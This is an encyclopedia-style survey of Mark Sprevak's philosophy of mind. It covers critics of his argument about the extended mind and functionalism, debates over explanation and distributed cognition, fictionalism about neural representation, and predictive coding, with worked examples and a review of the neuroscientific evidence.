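Shea (2020), in *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians*, rejects the step from the Martian intuition to coarse roles. He separates what makes something a psychological state at all from what makes it a particular kind of state, such as belief. An account of human belief can be quite detailed and include connections to consciousness and deliberate judgement. Martians would have their own set of connected states. Otto's notebook may lack the connections to his other states that it needs to hold human beliefs,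 and it isn't connected to any Martian's states either.

This is probably the most damaging reply, because Sprevak's wording of the Martian intuition requires only that Martians have mental states, not that they have ours. He could say that Shea's view makes it hard to explain why we would naturally call a Martian's pain "pain" and predict that the Martian will try to stop it. He could also ask for the general account of psychological states, which has to be loose enough to include Martian states and may turn out to include library visits too. But Sprevak would then have to show that a library visit connects with a person's other states in some systematic way.

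### Cognition and minds

Akagi accuses Sprevak of conflating two claims that Clark and Chalmers distinguished. The Tetris example is meant to show that cognitive processes extend beyond the head, and the Otto example that mental states such as beliefs also do. Akagi defends only a modest version of the first claim, based on a functionalism that defines states by the computations they take part in.

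Drayson draws the same distinction and uses it to limit Sprevak's argument. Functionalists known as psychofunctionalists leave it to scientific psychology to say which roles define mental states. They aim to explain human behaviour and have no particular need to allow for Martian minds. In Drayson's view, the Tetris argument needs only this kind of functionalism. The Otto argument depends more on our everyday concept of belief, so Sprevak's reasoning works only for that argument, if at all.

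The distinction is good, but it doesn't answer the calendar case, which involves a process rather than a belief. Psychofunctionalists also face another difficulty. If experiments on human beings fix what memory is, then a person without the generation effect has no memory, a conclusion Wheeler thinks no psychologist would accept. Psychofunctionalists can avoid this conclusion by letting psychologists use a more general concept of memory, but then they have to explain why that concept excludes notebooks.

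The critics also disagree about whether extended cognition needs functionalism. Wheeler thinks the two fit together naturally. He argues that nothing in the functionalist definition of a mental state puts the boundary of the thinking system at the skin. He takes parity to mean that inner and outer processes must meet the same standard, not that outer processes must resemble what happens in human heads. He therefore accepts that functionalism supports extension and resists only the move from there to the extreme cases.

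Drayson thinks one could reject functionalism and keep the parity principle. Functionalists say what it is to be a belief, whereas people who accept the principle need only hold that playing a certain role is normally enough. If she is right, Sprevak may have refuted functionalism without undermining extended cognition. But to answer his question about libraries, people who use the principle still need a theory of which roles are enough. Walter (2010), in *Cognitive extension*, thinks such a theory would make appeals to parity or functionalism superfluous, because once we know what makes a process cognitive, we can check directly whether any outside processes qualify. Milojević (2013), in *Functionally Extended Cognition*, is more hopeful. She denies that any known version of functionalism entails extended cognition, but proposes a new version to support it.

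### Could psychology settle the matter?

One could try to avoid the argument about definitions by asking whether psychologists produce better theories when they treat notebooks and screens as parts of the mind. If they do, their success would be a reason to believe that the mind really extends. This is an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Sprevak's supervisor, Peter Lipton, specialised in this form of reasoning.

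In "Inference to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition" (2010), Sprevak argues that the success of cognitive science can't show whether cognition extends beyond the organism. A rival view, embedded cognition, holds that thinking stays inside the organism but depends heavily on things outside it. When someone does long multiplication with pen and paper, for instance, the extended view treats the paper as part of the thinking process, while the embedded view treats it as a tool that breaks a hard problem into easy ones and stores the intermediate results. Both views allow for every movement of the pen and every mistake, and Sprevak holds that neither has a real advantage as an explanation. His argument therefore also counts against critics of extended cognition such as Rupert, who prefer the embedded view on explanatory grounds.

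Defenders of extended cognition may object that their theory is more unified, since it explains Otto's walk to the museum the same way as Inga's. But someone who holds the embedded view can also group notebooks with biological memory, as two ways of storing information, without calling the notebook part of Otto's mind.

In *Pluralist Explanationism and the Extended Mind*, Murphy uses Lipton's own work to argue that Sprevak's idea of inference to the best explanation is too narrow. Which explanation is best depends on what people already believe and what they want to know, including which contrast they have in mind (why this happened rather than that). Murphy thinks explanatory considerations can therefore favour the extended view in some contexts and the embedded view in others. That may well be how researchers should choose between the two ways of describing an experiment. It helps less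 with Sprevak's question, because the paper either is or isn't part of the thinking, and this shouldn't depend on the interests of whoever is asking.

Sprevak's encyclopedia entry describes a further argument for extended cognition. It holds that when brain, body and surroundings work together closely enough on a task, they form a single system, and the cognition belongs to the whole system. This argument doesn't rely on similarity to inner processes or on benefits to psychology. The usual objection is that it confuses causing something with being part of it. For example, a heater and a room constantly affect each other, but the room is not part of the heater.

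### A history of distributed cognition

Historians can study how people have thought with the help of objects and one another without first settling this dispute. The Arts and Humanities Research Council funded Sprevak and his colleagues to do this in "A History of Distributed Cognition". "Distributed cognition" here covers a family of views on which cognition is spread across brain, body and world. These include extended and embedded cognition, the view that the body itself shapes thought, and the view that thinking consists in active engagement with one's surroundings.

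The project aimed to find earlier forms of these ideas in literature, art and philosophy, and to use the modern theories to reinterpret how people in the past thought and worked. Renaissance readers, for example, often kept commonplace books, in which they copied out passages under headings for later use. These books clearly resemble Otto's notebook, and a historian can show how much their owners relied on them. That doesn't settle whether the books were literally part of their owners' minds, and the objections to Sprevak's argument apply here as much as they do to Otto.

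His collaborators were Miranda Anderson, a literary scholar who had written on the extended mind in the Renaissance; Douglas Cairns, a classicist at Edinburgh; Peter Garratt, who works on Victorian literature at Durham; and Michael Wheeler, the Stirling philosopher who had defended extended functionalism against him a few years earlier. Edinburgh University Press published the results in four volumes, all of which Anderson co-edited. Sprevak edited the first, *Distributed Cognition in Classical Antiquity*, with her and Cairns, and the last, *Distributed Cognition in Victorian Culture and Modernism*, with her and Garratt. Wheeler co-edited the two in between, on medieval and Renaissance culture and on the Enlightenment and Romanticism.

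## Does the brain represent and predict?

Sprevak argued in 2010 that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. If he is right, it matters whether brain states represent anything. Neuroscientists routinely say that they do, for example when they describe a cell in a rat's brain as representing one corner of a box. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a statement true, and even about whether it refers to the same kind of representation as statements about beliefs and perceptions.

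On a June 2025 podcast from the neuroscience publication The Transmitter (2025), several philosophers and a neuroscientist discussed the word "representation". The philosopher Rosa Cao did not mind neuroscientists using it for things that have little to do with mental representations, as long as nobody switches between the two senses and mistakes the switch for an explanation. Another philosopher, Edouard Machery, thought neuroscientists already keep the two senses apart.

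### Representation as a useful fiction

A realist about neural representation thinks that the rat's cell literally stands for the corner. Realists therefore have to explain, in terms of physics and biology, what gives the cell its content. Philosophers call this the problem of naturalising representation, and they have not agreed on a solution after more than forty years of work. An eliminativist thinks that nothing in the brain represents anything and that neuroscientists should stop saying otherwise. This removes the problem, but neuroscientists would lose the vocabulary they use to describe their results and form new hypotheses.

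Fictionalists try to keep the vocabulary of representation and avoid the problem by treating talk of neural representations as useful but not literally true. A chemistry teacher can likewise help a class by saying that chlorine "wants" another electron, without having to explain how atoms come to have desires.

In *Fictionalism about Neural Representations* (2013), Sprevak develops this position and then raises two objections to it. He first argues that fictionalists still face the problem of naturalising representation. One reason to agree is that scientists have to think up and understand the fiction, so their own thoughts must be about something. If those thoughts get their content from neural representations, the fiction depends on the things it was meant to replace. Otherwise, fictionalists have to explain where the content comes from.

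His other objection is that fictional representations can't explain what cognitive scientists use representations to explain. Suppose scientists say that a rat turned left at a junction because its cells represented food on the left. If the cells represented nothing, that can't be why the rat turned, just as Sherlock Holmes can't be the reason the police made an arrest. And if the explanation succeeds, that is a reason to believe the representations are real.

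Later fictionalists have replied that we may need to talk of representations to understand the brain even if there are none, just as physicists use frictionless planes to explain how real objects slide. But a physicist can explain why the frictionless plane is a good guide: the real friction is small. The second objection is hard to answer because a fictionalist who can point to a similar fact about the rat's cells has given realists a good candidate for what representation is, while one who can't has left the usefulness of the fiction unexplained.

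Fictionalism assumes that scientists infer that representations exist from what representations explain. Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2018 that neuroscientists have already observed them, which would make fictionalism pointless. Drayson's *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* (2025) defends the older view that they are inferred. Neither this debate nor Sprevak's two objections solve the realist's problem.

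### Two kinds of probability

In "Two Kinds of Information Processing in Cognition" (2020), Sprevak assumes only that it is useful to describe the brain as representing things, so a fictionalist could accept his argument. The argument uses the mathematician Claude Shannon's concept of information, in which an outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 carries 3. Anything with several possible outcomes and a probability for each has information in this sense, so we have to ask which outcomes and probabilities a researcher has in mind.

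Suppose a group of cells in the visual cortex fires on one trial in eight, so each firing carries 3 bits. Suppose also that each firing represents a line as equally likely to be vertical or tilted. Finding out that the line is vertical would then supply 1 bit. If the animal learns that vertical lines are more common, the same firing might come to represent the line as having a 3/4 chance of being vertical and a 1/4 chance of being tilted. Finding out that it is vertical would then supply only about 0.4 bits. But the cells could still fire on one trial in eight, in which case each firing would still carry 3 bits.

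The probability that the cells fire is an objective fact about the brain, whereas the probabilities they represent are the brain's guesses. Those guesses can be wrong even about what is possible, as when someone hopes to win a lottery they never entered. Sprevak argues that the two kinds of probability would remain distinct even in a creature whose guesses were all exactly right, because those guesses would still be estimates.

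The distinction matters for naturalising representation, because many theories try to build content out of objective probabilities. On Fred Dretske's early theory, a brain state represents a face only if a face is certain to be present given that state. Some later theories require only that the state make a face more likely. These theories assign content to each brain state separately. But the probability the brain assigns to a face should depend on the probability it assigns to a person, even if different cells represent the two. Sprevak thinks it is unclear how to extend the theories to cover this. Models on which the brain represents probabilities therefore add to the realist's problem, since they take content for granted and make it more complicated.

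Sprevak also finds both kinds of probability in the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston hopes will explain how all living things work. In one version, a brain minimises "free energy" by bringing its guesses closer to those of an ideal reasoner. In another, an organism minimises it by avoiding physical states that would probably kill it. Good reasoning usually helps an animal survive, but an animal that reasons very badly might still survive if it lives somewhere very safe, and a sudden catastrophe might kill one that reasons perfectly.

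### Predictive coding at three levels

Friston is also a leading advocate of predictive coding, the theory that the brain predicts its sensory input and uses its errors to correct itself. Sprevak wrote four survey papers on the theory in 2021. *Philosophy Compass* published the introduction in January 2024, and the other three are available as preprints.

In *Predictive coding I* (2024), Sprevak separates predictive coding from five ideas that people often confuse with it: that the brain encodes sensory signals efficiently, that prior beliefs shape what we perceive, that cognition involves reducing prediction errors, that the brain makes probabilistic inferences, and that it learns a model of how the world produces its sensations (a generative model). All five have wide support in neuroscience, and someone could accept them all and still reject predictive coding.

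A video file, for instance, can save space by storing only what changes between frames, without any hypothesis about what the film shows. Some theories of learning also hold that dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. That difference is a prediction error about reward, not about sensory input as in predictive coding.

Predictive coding is much more ambitious, because it proposes a single task and a single algorithm for the whole of cognition. The remaining papers examine this proposal at three levels, which come from the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level describes what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level describes the steps it follows, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. For example, a shop till adds up prices so that customers pay the right total. It might add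 one column at a time, carrying digits, and it might use cogs or transistors to do so.

The computational level is the subject of Sprevak's *Predictive coding II* (2021). The claim here is that the brain's task is to minimise its errors in predicting sensory input over the long term. Suppose someone expects a barking dog to be 10 metres away, but the sound suggests 14. Each figure has a precision, which measures how reliable it is (technically, 1 divided by the variance). If the expectation has precision 1 and the sound has precision 3, then:

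- the prediction error is 14 − 10 = 4
- its weight is 3/(1 + 3) = 3/4
- the new estimate is 10 + (3/4 × 4) = 13

On a windy day the sound might have a precision of only 1/3. The weight of the error would then be 1/4, and the estimate would rise only to 11.

This formula gives the answer 13 in one step. *Predictive coding III* (2021) describes the algorithm, an artificial neural network that reaches such answers gradually. Some of its units hold predictions and others hold errors. In the dog example, the prediction starts at 10. The sound pulls it up with a strength of 3 × (14 − 10) = 12, and the prior expectation doesn't yet pull it down. If the prediction moves by a tenth of the net pull, it goes to 11.2. The pulls are now 3 × 2.8 = 8.4 upwards and 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 downwards, so it goes to 11.92, then to about 12.35, and continues towards 13, where the two pulls cancel. The full network has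 many such units arranged in layers, and the strengths of the connections between prediction and error units encode the generative model.

An experiment in which people answer "13" would therefore support the computational claim, but it would not show that their brains use this algorithm. Sprevak had relied on the same distinction between a result and the method of reaching it in his criticisms of Searle and Chalmers.

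He and Ryan Smith also wrote a tutorial, *An Introduction to Predictive Processing Models of Perception and Decision-Making*, for the journal *Topics in Cognitive Science*. The first half traces predictive coding from early ideas about efficient coding in vision. The rest introduces active inference, a related theory more concerned with planning. On this theory, an agent chooses between courses of action partly by how much it expects to learn from each. Someone unsure where the dog is, for example, might stop and look before walking on.

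### Evidence from the brain

Sprevak (2021), in *Predictive coding IV*, discusses how the brain might implement predictive coding. The most common proposal places it in the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain. Error units are supposed to be groups of pyramidal cells (the most common type of neuron there) near the surface, and prediction units are supposed to be groups of larger pyramidal cells deeper down. Errors travel up from areas close to the senses, and predictions travel back down. Dopamine, acetylcholine or synchronised firing might set the precision of an error by making the error cells respond more strongly.

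Sprevak reports that direct evidence for this division between shallow and deep cells is inconclusive. Even the direction of the signals depends on how one divides the network into layers. In an influential 1999 model, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard group the units so that errors travel up and predictions travel down. Michael Spratling groups the same units differently, which reverses these directions. Both versions use the same algorithm, but a recording that supports one would count against the other.

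Walsh, McGovern and colleagues reviewed the experiments in *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception* (2020). Andy Clark, one of the theory's best-known defenders, was a co-author. The brain responds less to a repeated stimulus, which fits predictive coding, but the cells may simply have become less responsive. A team led by Christopher Summerfield tried to separate these explanations by scanning a brain area that responds to faces. Expected repetitions produced much smaller responses than unexpected ones, so expectation seems to matter as well as repetition.

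The brain also responds when an expected stimulus fails to appear. This is difficult to explain without some kind of prediction, but predictive coding doesn't easily explain it either. If an error is the input minus the prediction, a missing stimulus produces a negative error, and neurons can't fire at a negative rate. The response may come partly from prediction cells.

Peter Kok and colleagues also tested the proposed layers directly by showing people notched discs arranged so that they seemed to see a triangle. Activity increased in the deep layers of the primary visual cortex at the place where the illusory triangle appeared, as it should if deep cells carry predictions. Sprevak cautions that in such studies, experimenters may be able to recover a prediction from a layer's activity even if the brain doesn't use that activity as a prediction. Together, the experiments provide good evidence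 that expectations affect sensory processing, but much weaker evidence for separate prediction and error cells that exchange signals as the algorithm requires.

The question was still open in 2025, when the review *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing* proposed new recordings in mice and primates. One aim is to find out whether the brain uses the same mechanism to handle a missing stimulus, a badly timed one, and one that doesn't match the animal's own movement.

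### Could any evidence count against it?

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after one has measured them. This is a difficulty for predictive coding, since enough heavily weighted prediction error should be able to correct any assumption in the network. Sprevak suggests that defenders of the theory can appeal to how the brain implements the network. The assumption behind the illusion may depend on parts of the brain that learning can't easily change, and no physical network is as flexible as the mathematical one.

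This answer is reasonable but risky. If defenders can attribute every awkward result to the hardware, and can count anything in or around the body as hardware, nothing could show that the theory is false. Friston has described whole organisms as models of their environments, and Clark has suggested that having lungs is a kind of "expectation" of staying above water. Clark doesn't want to take this literally. He denies that skin which heals after a cut predicts an unbroken surface, and he reserves "predict" for what a model in the nervous system does. Sprevak doubts that Clark can make this distinction clearly, especially since Clark also accepts that laptops and smartphones can influence how much weight an error gets.

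This closely resembles the triviality problem for the mapping account. Researchers can avoid it by fixing in advance which physical states correspond to which parts of the algorithm, for example by requiring that the average firing rate of certain deep cells encode the prediction. But if the test fails, they may have shown only that they chose the wrong correspondence.

Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, go further and argue that researchers can adjust such models to fit even impossible phenomena, so predictive processing is a framework for building models rather than a unifying theory. Some of these adjustments do have testable consequences, however. When an expected stimulus produces an unusually large response, defenders may say that its error had high precision. But higher precision should also make the response earlier and raise its frequency, which researchers can check.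 Samara (2026), in *Predict this*, proposes minimal commitments that would make such explanations testable.

Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, are far more confident. They hold that the view of perception as inference now dominates neuroscience, and they use the history of predictive coding to generate hypotheses about the brain's anatomy and physiology. But Sprevak separates predictive coding from several popular ideas, including perception as inference, so even if they are right about the latter, that doesn't establish the more specific theory. In his 2021 paper on implementation, he concluded that the fully unified version of predictive coding was still more a hope than a worked-out theory. He added that researchers could defend some of its claims without the others, or apply it to only part of cognition. For instance, someone could accept its algorithm as an account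 of early vision and leave open how people plan a holiday.
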